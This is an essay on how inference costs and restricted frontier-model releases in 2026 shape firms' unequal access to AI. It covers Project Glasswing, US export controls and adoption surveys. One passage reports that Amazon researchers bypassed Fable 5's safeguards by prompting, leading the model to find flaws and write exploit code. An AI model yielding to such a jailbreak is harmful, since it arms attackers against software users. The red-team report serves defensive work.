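### What unequal budgets do to access

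Ord saw early on that inference scaling could make access less equal. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled Andy Warhol's remark that the president and the bum on the corner drink the same Coke. Ord thought the era of everyone getting the same product was over for AI, because OpenAI was introducing a plan that cost ten times as much as the existing one. A rich customer could buy little extra when most of a model's cost was in training, but can pay for better answers when each one needs more computing.

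Ord developed the argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If developers mainly use the extra inference to answer customers' questions, the first models as capable as humans will have less impact, because they will be expensive to run. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, will also matter less, because a free copy doesn't help much if its owner can't afford the computers to run it at length. In the later *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord describes the importance of open models as only "somewhat" lower.

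Ord thought the consequences would be different if developers mainly used the extra inference in their own training programmes. A developer could run a model for a long time on many problems and then train a smaller model to reach the same answers quickly. Customers would pay little for the improvement once it was released, but the developer would have it first.

Epoch AI accepts that the cost of inference is a burden but doubts that it will last. In its example, an AI becomes able to do a complicated programming job for $50,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Gundlach and colleagues worry more about the newest capabilities. They note that many consumers can use the best available models today, but that access could narrow to organisations with large budgets if the cost of the best results keeps rising. Both can be right, because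 the cost of a given job can fall while the cost of the best results available rises.

Sharp and colleagues offer a way to separate the kinds of inequality involved. They wrote about agents, but most of their framework also fits oracles. They distinguish three dimensions:

- *Availability* is whether someone can use a system at all. It must be on offer and legal where they are, and they must also be able to afford it and know how to use it.
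- *Quality* covers the system's intelligence, speed and reliability, the tools and databases it can reach, and how it tends to behave, such as how aggressively it negotiates.
- *Quantity* is how many copies someone can run at once.

Subscription prices make the availability of systems on general sale fairly equal among firms in rich countries, though the strongest systems are sometimes not for sale. Quality is also fairly equal among those who pay by the token. Money makes the most difference to quantity, and a larger quantity can partly make up for lower quality. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents, so developers are no longer the only ones who can organise large teams of agents, but customers still pay for every token the agents use.

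### When a bigger budget matters

Suppose two firms want the same answer, each attempt costs $100 and has a 2% chance of success, and checking is cheap. A firm with $1,000 can make ten attempts and has an 18% chance of getting the answer, while a firm with $10,000 can make a hundred and has an 87% chance. Both would almost certainly succeed if each attempt had a 50% chance, and both would almost certainly fail if each had a 0.02% chance. The budget gap therefore matters most for questions that are hard but feasible.

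A larger budget also matters for a limited time. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, the poorer firm can make 130 attempts with the same $1,000, and its chance of success rises to 93%. How serious the year's delay is depends on the answer. A firm that learns a year late how to plan delivery routes more efficiently has lost a year of savings, but one that identifies a molecule the richer firm has already patented is too late to claim it.

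In this example, though, the poorer firm should be able to borrow the extra $9,000. If the answer is worth $1m, spending that much to raise the chance of getting it from 18% to 87% is an excellent investment, so a small difference in budgets shouldn't matter much. Borrowing is harder when the run costs $6.5m and nobody knows the chance of success beforehand. A large firm can pay for twenty such runs and accept that most will fail, but one might bankrupt a small firm. A large firm may also gain more from the same answer, as in the product launch, so it has reason to spend more even if both could raise the money.

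A cheaper model is good enough for much ordinary work. Sharp and colleagues expect this wherever the gains from better models taper off, and Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 rather than Fable 5.2 for most everyday work. Anthropic's own test results suggest that the two models perform similarly on such work. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable met 66% of the marking criteria and Opus 61%, while Opus came out slightly ahead in the head-to-head rating. The difference was much larger on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, where Fable scored 41% and Opus 21%.

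Whether an answer is good enough also depends on what competitors have. A firm that uses AI to fill in its tax return loses nothing if another firm's AI is slightly better at it. But in a bidding war or a lawsuit, a slightly better answer can decide who wins, so both sides have a reason to keep spending even when a cheap model would give them a sensible answer.

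## Who has been allowed to use the strongest systems?

Spending more gets better answers only from systems that are for sale. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld their strongest models from most customers for weeks or months, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the US government ordered or asked them to. The stated reason was nearly always computer security. A model that can find weaknesses in a program would help attackers exploit them as much as it helps the program's owner fix them.

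### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to put on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners that could use it: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The partners were to look for flaws in their own programs and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

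Price had little to do with who got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100m of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. If 50 partners had shared the full amount equally, each would have had $2m, enough for 16 billion tokens of output. A firm outside the project could not have bought any access for $2m.

Anthropic restricted access to the model because it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic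 attributes these results to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, so it could not remove the dangerous part and sell the rest. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared a rise in large-scale attacks that year. Simon Willison, who had no stake in the decision, judged it reasonable in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

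Many of the flaws had no fix yet in April. For these, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once they are published, anyone can use it to check that the company had them in April. Meanwhile, Anthropic, a private company, held a list of unrepaired weaknesses in much of the world's software, found largely by having a model read code and report flaws. Criminals and intelligence agencies would have paid a great deal to see that list.

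On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives two criteria: a successful attack on the organisation's software could be catastrophic, and the organisation must meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then the first 50 or so partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and checking and repairing them had become harder than finding them. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and it wanted defenders to use the time before then.

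The 100-million estimate makes sense as a way to prevent the most harm with the fewest partners, but it is also close to a measure of market reach. A company whose software runs on a billion devices easily meets it, while a startup with a competing product and 50,000 users doesn't, even though each of its users is just as exposed. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Two hundred partners are at most 0.2% of that number.

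### The directive of 12 June

The public first got access to a model of this class on 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, when Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. When Fable users ask about certain cybersecurity or biology topics, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

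Three days later, at 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available. As Anthropic describes it, nothing in the order stopped the company's American staff from continuing to use Fable and Mythos.

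The order was legally an export control. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or transfer within the country. Bloomberg News saw a copy of the letter, and its report, reprinted by News Times (2026), mentions threats of civil and criminal penalties but no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

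An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog discusses whether an American company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and reads the reply. The law is unsettled. If a reply does count as an export, the export controls on sensitive equipment could also determine who may ask an American oracle a question, even if the model never leaves the data centre.

The government acted because of a report by researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor. When the company gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in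 that result. But it also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's own testing body, came to agree that the safeguards were very strong.

The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for listed organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). A source told Hiru News that many of the approved companies already belonged to Project Glasswing, so the government's list seems to have largely followed Anthropic's.

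On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models that surpass the best existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

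Critics objected as much to how the government made the decision as to the decision itself. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe and Zoom, wrote to Lutnick within days. A congressional letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) included a question about how the new use of export law would affect American competitiveness. In July the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order beforehand and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

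### GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to limit the initial release to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American developer before a launch. About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 became partly available again.

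Accounts differ on who chose the participating companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company's participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected that it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and defenders, and said it should not become the normal way to release a model.

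OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, after more testing by CAISI. Shortly before the launch, a White House official denied that the administration had given permission, since an executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing of new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the official as saying that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". In principle, OpenAI could therefore have refused. But the Commerce Department had just used a different law to take a competitor's product off the market within an hour or two of the close of business, and OpenAI's executives would have had to consider whether theirs might be next.

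These are the periods for which most customers had to wait:

| System | Who could use it in the meantime | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Mythos-class model | About 50 partners, then about 200 | 7 April to 9 June | 63 days |
| Fable 5 | No customers | 12 June to 1 July | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | No customers at first; over 100 US organisations from 26 June | 12 June to 1 July | 14 days for those on the list, at least 19 for others |
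| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | 26 June to 9 July | 13 days |

The government's restrictions were short. Most companies can't design a product in thirteen days, let alone take a market from a competitor, but that is plenty of time for a trader to profit or for someone to file a patent first. Anthropic's own restriction lasted much longer, and it never completely ended for the version with fewer safeguards.

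One restriction came from a shortage of chips rather than a security concern. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would run GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, but only for selected customers at first. A bank with this access could get the same answer sooner than a bank without it, even if both were willing to pay.

### One model, two sets of answers

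Since the summer, both developers have sold their strongest models widely but reserved some answers for vetted users. IT Brief UK reported that GPT-5.6's more sensitive security functions stayed restricted after the model went on general sale. Qualified people and organisations can get broader use of them through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI had already given approved organisations versions with relaxed safeguards during the preview.

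Anthropic moved to a similar system on 6 October. Its expanded Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. All three include Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access. Outsiders no longer needed an invitation to Glasswing, but this change came 26 weeks after the first partners were announced.

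An ordinary customer may not notice the difference until a question touches on security. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and the filter it added in June blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Suppose two companies sell accounting software and both pay for the model, but only one has passed the vetting. If each asks the model to find security holes in its own program before a release, the company that hasn't passed gets its reply from an older model.

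The vetted company's advantage depends on how much better the strong model is at the task. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report suggest that the difference is small or zero for simple flaws, but it is probably large for the kind of flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

### The Federal Reserve's wait

In April the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, called the heads of the largest banks to a meeting in Washington to warn them about Mythos. RTÉ reported that the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, but the head of JPMorgan could not. JPMorgan was the only bank among the partners Anthropic had named.

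The Federal Reserve itself still lacked access to the model, according to a CNBC report republished as *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). On 15 July, 99 days after the launch of Glasswing, its chairman, Kevin Warsh, told a Senate committee that he was still asking for Mythos and other advanced models for the Federal Reserve and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. Throughout those 99 days, a bank that the Federal Reserve supervises could search its own systems with a tool that its supervisor couldn't use. The release of Fable 5 can't have helped much, since its safeguards block much of the work that the Federal Reserve wanted to do.

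It isn't clear who was responsible. Anthropic didn't immediately respond to CNBC, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment. Semafor reported that the Treasury was also seeking access in April. Relations between Anthropic and Washington were poor at the time because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology leaders at federal agencies complained in June that the White House hadn't told them how to get or use the model. So the Federal Reserve may have been waiting for its own government as much as for Anthropic. Either way, it could not buy the model, and money was plainly not the obstacle, since the Federal Reserve can create dollars.

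Anthropic had admitted partners from more than 15 countries in early June, but the approvals of 26 June went only to American organisations. Four days later, the company was still working with the government to restore access for the rest. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of access had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. A European hospital network could meet all of Anthropic's criteria and still lose access because the US government sent the company a letter.

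Small firms had the weakest claim to access. They rarely run software that 100 million people depend on, and few have the staff to meet a developer's security requirements or to lobby a cabinet secretary.

### Inside the developers

The first people to use a frontier model are the developer's own staff. Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for several weeks before the April announcement, and many of the partners had been using it for several weeks too. The public therefore waited longer for a model of that class than the nine weeks between the published dates. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the 20 companies got it. Later in the year, OpenAI's unreleased model solved the Navier–Stokes problem while customers were using GPT-6 Astra.

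Outsiders sometimes get to use an unreleased model too. In early November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. Roughly, the theorem means that for yes-or-no questions, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has been certified in Lean, a proof-checking program, and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

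Here a client firm got an important answer from a model that the public couldn't use. The firm was a startup, so such access doesn't go only to large companies. But a competing startup with the same idea and more money couldn't simply have bought the same access, because the model wasn't on general sale.

It is harder to judge how much the unreleased model mattered. The startup's system might also have found the proof with a commercially available model, and only a second run with such a model could settle that. The result is now public, and like the Riemann hypothesis, it is more useful for building a reputation than a product. But the same arrangement would work for a question about a drug or a battery, and the client firm would then have good reason to keep the answer secret.

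### Security against fairness

The case for restriction rests partly on the risk of leaks, which grows with the number of organisations that have access. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use the model, for example through a stolen password. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and over 99% with 5,000. A company that wants the most repairs for the least risk should therefore start with a few organisations whose software reaches the most people. The argument weakens over time, because each repaired flaw leaves less for an attacker to exploit and because other developers will eventually release similar models.

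People without access to a restricted system can still get some of the benefit. When Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel, which most of the world's servers run, the maintainers fixed them for everyone, including the competitors of every Glasswing partner. An answer that prevents a loss is still useful when others have it too. But a firm outside the project has to look for flaws in its own private code with weaker tools, and if attackers get comparable models before it does, it will have had less time to prepare. The suspension in June reduced the time available even to firms inside the project. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Bloomberg Government that it narrowed the time defenders had left.

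Critics object mainly to who decides which organisations get access. Anthropic wrote the criteria for Glasswing, applied them and named only some of the organisations it chose. The published list included Google, which builds its own frontier models, but not OpenAI. The government's approvals were no more open. One critic quoted by Hiru News said they put "too much power in the hands of the government" and raised questions about the rule of law. A firm that Anthropic or the government leaves out may not learn why and has no obvious place to appeal.

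Anthropic's defenders have a good argument for how it chose who got access in the first few weeks. They can say that nobody has proposed a quicker way to choose, and that a slow, fair procedure in April might have left thousands of flaws open for longer. The argument is less convincing for July, when the central bank was still asking for access and Anthropic had had time to vet 150 more organisations.

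Whether the partners gained commercially is unknown. No published study compares their sales or market share with those of similar firms that Anthropic left out, and such a comparison would be difficult because Anthropic chose many of the partners for being large already. Cisco and Nvidia, for example, would probably have had a good year without Mythos. The security industry would be the best place to look, because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had early access to a tool directly relevant to their products. Fear of AI attacks helps every security vendor, so to show a benefit from early access, a study would have to find that these two companies' sales grew faster than those of similar-sized vendors that got the model months later, and that the difference began after April.

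## Do better answers favour large firms over small ones?

Even if every firm could buy the same AI on the same terms, some would earn more from its answers than others. A chain with 2,000 shops can apply a good answer about pricing in all of them, so it has more to gain and more reason to pay. It is also more likely to own the complementary assets (capital, data, staff, factories and distribution) needed to profit from an answer. But a small shop may have more to learn, because the chain already employs lawyers, analysts and specialist buyers. The shop's owner can't afford them, but can now put many of the same questions to an AI for $20 a month.

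Which effect is stronger depends partly on why small firms have survived so far. One old explanation is that their owners know things that managers in a distant head office can't.

### Hayek's argument

In a 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek made the general case for leaving decisions to the people who have the relevant knowledge. He was replying to the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a well-informed planning board could run a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek argued that no board could be well enough informed, because only people on the spot know which lorries are about to travel half empty, or which spare stock could fill a gap in supplies. Some of this knowledge is out of date within hours, and some is hard to put into words.

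A company's headquarters plans for its branches much as a planning board plans for an economy, so the same problem limits how well a large firm can be run from the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, predict that when AI can collect local knowledge and make sense of it centrally, firms will grow larger, industries will become more concentrated and local managers will have less freedom.

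### Two cafés and a headquarters

Their model has two local managers and a headquarters. In one example, a café franchise, each manager runs one café, and either the manager or the headquarters can own it. First the three agree on who owns what. Then each decides how much effort to put in. A manager might spend evenings learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally they do business and divide the income.

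No contract can specify this effort, so each of them bears the full burden of their own effort and then has to bargain over the income it produces. Everyone therefore makes less effort than would be best for the group. Ownership matters because an owner can keep running a café if the bargaining fails, and so can hold out for more.

The model divides the income using the Shapley value, a standard rule in game theory. Each party's share is the income it adds when it joins the business, averaged over the six orders in which the three could join one at a time. A manager joins last and completes the group in two of the six orders (a weight of ⅓), and joins when only the headquarters is there in one (⅙). In the other three (½), the headquarters hasn't joined yet, so the manager adds only what he or she could earn alone, because the model assumes the managers can't do business without the headquarters.

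Two numbers determine which kind of ownership works better:

- *λ* (lambda) is how many times more an extra bit of effort produces when the headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. It is at least 1.
- *α* (alpha) is the share of that effort's value that a manager could get alone, with one café and no headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort adds $60 to what the manager and the headquarters can earn from one café. If *λ* is 1.5, the hour adds $90 when they have both cafés. Suppose it also adds $90 when all three work together. If *α* is 0.1, a manager who owns a café would gain $6 from that hour without the headquarters.

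If the headquarters owns both cafés, a manager without it has nothing to run, so the manager's return on the extra hour is:

*⅓ × $90 + ⅙ × $90 + ½ × $0 = $45*

If each manager owns a café, the headquarters and one manager have only one café between them, but the manager can also earn something alone:

*⅓ × $90 + ⅙ × $60 + ½ × $6 = $43*

The manager therefore has slightly more reason to work hard when the headquarters owns everything. The first term is the same in both cases, so central ownership gives the manager more when *λ*/6 is greater than 1/6 + *α*/2. Multiplying by six gives Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's condition:

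*λ > 1 + 3α*

The headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés. If the condition holds, all three work harder and the business as a whole earns more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because extra effort from the headquarters can sometimes make up for less from the managers. With *λ* at 1.5, the result depends on how well managers could do alone:

| *α* | *λ* must exceed | Manager's return if headquarters owns both cafés | Manager's return if managers own them |
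|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | $45 | $40 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | $45 | $43 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | $45 | $46 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | $45 | $55 |

### What changes when knowledge can move

This version leaves out Hayek's point, because the headquarters can run a café perfectly well without its manager's knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore add a second version, in which a café is useless without what its manager knows and the manager can't pass that knowledge on. If the headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager joins it, the other café can't be used. The manager's return under central ownership falls to ⅓ × $90 + ⅙ × $60 = $40, against $43 when the managers own the cafés. Local ownership is now better however large *λ* is, provided that a manager could earn something alone.

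AI can undo this result by making local knowledge transferable. Sales software can record that one neighbourhood buys a lot of peppermint ice cream, which a head office would once have had to learn from the shopkeeper. A model trained on transcripts can pick up habits that good employees have never put into words. AI can also find patterns that local staff had not noticed, such as signs of fraud spread across thousands of transactions. Once the headquarters has both the knowledge and the café, the first version of the economic model applies again. The manager's return under central ownership goes back up from $40 to $45, and central ownership is again the better arrangement.

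Hayek's other obstacle was that no single mind could handle so much information even if it all arrived. For a business with *N* branches whose headquarters can process information from only *K* of them, the model's condition becomes:

*λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))*

With 100 cafés, and with *λ* still at 1.5 and *α* at 0.1, the condition holds only if the headquarters can follow at least 74 of them. If it could follow only 50, *λ* would have to be above 2.2. AI raises *K* because it can read far more reports, orders and complaints than any group of executives.

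### Reasons to doubt the prediction

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions local. People are still better than machines at some physical work and at reading a customer's face. AI can fail in rare situations for which it has little data, and people's tastes may be too peculiar to predict. Some decisions have to be made faster than a signal can reach the centre and return, and local knowledge is especially useful when conditions are changing quickly. Merger control, privacy law and professional licensing can limit centralisation, and people may want a human judge or coach. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these forces to weaken, but they make the strong assumption that AI can do all human cognitive work.

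A more serious difficulty, at least for oracles, is that AI can also make a headquarters' expertise available to its branches, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig briefly acknowledge. Local ownership can then become practical where it wasn't before. A café owner who can ask an AI about employment law, menu prices and suppliers has less need of a franchise. In the model, this would raise *α*, and in the table a small rise, from 0.1 to 0.2, is enough to make local ownership better for the manager again.

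The model can predict larger or smaller firms, depending on whether AI helps the centre more than the person on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the centre will usually gain more where branches depend heavily on each other. They don't estimate *λ* or *α* for any real business, so the prediction has to be judged by what has happened to firms.

### Superstar firms

Some companies centralised their decisions long before language models. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". This was close to an oracle in the sense used here, since the system gave answers and the staff acted on them. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff decided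 what each store would stock.

Large chains have since taken over much of American retailing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest firms' share of the sector rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. The economist David Autor and colleagues (2020) associate this trend with "superstar firms", highly productive companies that win a growing share of sales while spending relatively little of their income on labour.

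Other research that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite links the trend to computers. Firms that invested heavily in information technology grew larger, mostly in sales rather than staff, and industries that spent heavily on software later became more concentrated. These findings don't prove that computers caused the change. Retail chains also grew by buying competitors, and firms that are already successful can afford more software.

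Tania Babina and colleagues (2024) measured American firms' investment in AI by how many of their employees had AI skills. Firms that invested more grew faster, mainly by developing new products. Most of this growth was among larger firms, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. This is the most direct evidence that AI favours large firms, but it comes from the years before ChatGPT, when using AI usually meant hiring specialists to build it. A firm that can subscribe to a capable model no longer needs such a team, though it may still need good data and people who know what to ask.

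### Which firms use AI now

Large firms still use AI more than small ones in every official survey. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the results as a six-survey moving average, up to the release of 22 October 2026. Ireland's Central Statistics Office and *Firm Size and Sector Gaps in Enterprise AI Adoption* (2026), which uses Eurostat data for Germany, give comparable figures for 2025.

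| Country | Smaller firms using AI | Largest firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | 23.8% (20–49 employees) | 40.7% (250 or more) |
| Ireland, 2025 | 17.2% ("small") | 57.7% ("large") |
| Germany, 2025 | 23.1% (10–49 employees) | 57.0% (largest size group) |

According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), AI use grew between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with 20 or more employees, but not significantly among smaller ones. Since most firms are small, the share of firms using AI understates the share of people who work at such firms. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), 18% of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

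Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on the question asked and the firms sampled. The Census figure for all firms had reached 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, while the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September. The gap between firm sizes also depends on the kind of AI. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) compares two surveys and finds that adoption differs less among the smaller size groups in one of them, especially for language models. This is plausible because any firm can use a chatbot, whereas a machine-learning system for warehouses is useful only to firms that have one.

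These surveys count a firm that asked a chatbot one question last week the same as a bank with 5,000 daily users. Spending is a better measure of how much firms use AI. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives. The median firm with at least 500 employees expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median smaller firm $12,500. But the smaller firms that invested in AI spent somewhat more per employee. Both groups expected AI to raise output per worker by about 3% that year.

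Large firms do have a clear lead in some complementary assets. In 2025, 69% of large companies in the EU used business intelligence software, which analyses a company's data to help it make decisions, compared with 11% of small ones (The Brussels Times, *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*). If a manager asks an oracle which products to drop, a company with five years of sales and costs for each product can give the oracle what it needs for a good answer. A company with only unsorted receipts will get general advice about dropping unprofitable products.

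### Nine in ten executives reported no gain

If large firms were already turning better answers into much higher productivity, their executives should be reporting it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, National Bureau of Economic Research, February 2026, revised March 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 about how AI had affected their firms over the previous three years. On average, 89% reported no effect on sales per employee, and more than 90% reported no effect on the number of employees.

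About 31% of the firms didn't use AI. If all of these reported no effect, about 84% of the firms that used it also reported none. Many used it only lightly. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and only 41% of the firms used language models to generate text, the most common application.

Yotzov and colleagues estimate that AI raised sales per employee by an average of 0.29% over the three years. They asked executives to choose between broad ranges, then counted an effect of less than 5% as 2.5% and a larger one as 7.5%. Only 11% of firms reported any effect, so the average among those firms was about 2.6%. Even if large firms had gained 0.6% and small ones nothing, the difference would hardly have changed which firms were ahead. AI is therefore unlikely to have given large firms in general a big productivity advantage by the end of 2025.

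The survey is weaker evidence about exceptional firms. A company that doubled its sales per employee would be recorded as gaining 7.5%, the same as one that gained 6%, and concentration can rise a lot if just a few companies do extremely well. Most of the three years also passed before the strongest models of 2026 existed, and the answers depend on how well executives can judge AI's effects. Executives credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025, but their own estimates of its effect on revenue and employment implied only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues, who reported this gap, think the extra revenue may take longer to arrive.

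McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a delay with an earlier kind of AI, the industrial AI used in American factories. In Census data from 2017 and 2021, it reduced productivity and profits at first, while firms reorganised production, and the gains came later. The early losses were concentrated among older businesses. So a long-established firm may own more of the assets needed to profit from AI, but also have more to reorganise before it can.

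The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with an average productivity gain of 1.4%. In the British data, which let the researchers control for industry and other characteristics, executives at larger firms expected larger gains. But 60% of executives overall expected no effect.

### Who benefits from the same advice

Experiments can answer the narrower question of what happens when different people get the same AI. The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker performers catch up comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied an AI assistant that suggested replies to 5,172 support agents. According to Alex Imas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, the agents' productivity rose 15% on average. Less experienced agents improved by 30–35%, but the top fifth got hardly any faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

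The company introduced the assistant in stages from autumn 2020, and team managers chose which agents to train first, according to Seiro Ito's notes *Generative AI at work*. Because access wasn't random, the researchers compared how agents' performance changed after they got the assistant with how it changed among those who didn't have it yet. They found no sign that the two groups' performance had followed different trends beforehand, though random assignment would have been more convincing.

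These agents all worked in support for one large software company, so the study is about inequality between workers and doesn't show that AI will help small firms catch up with large ones. The assistant also helped in a way very close to what Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe. Software that learns from the conversations of good agents can pass their habits on to new ones. The novices benefit, but the company also keeps knowledge it used to lose when a good agent resigned, so it can pull ahead of its competitors even as its workers become more equal.

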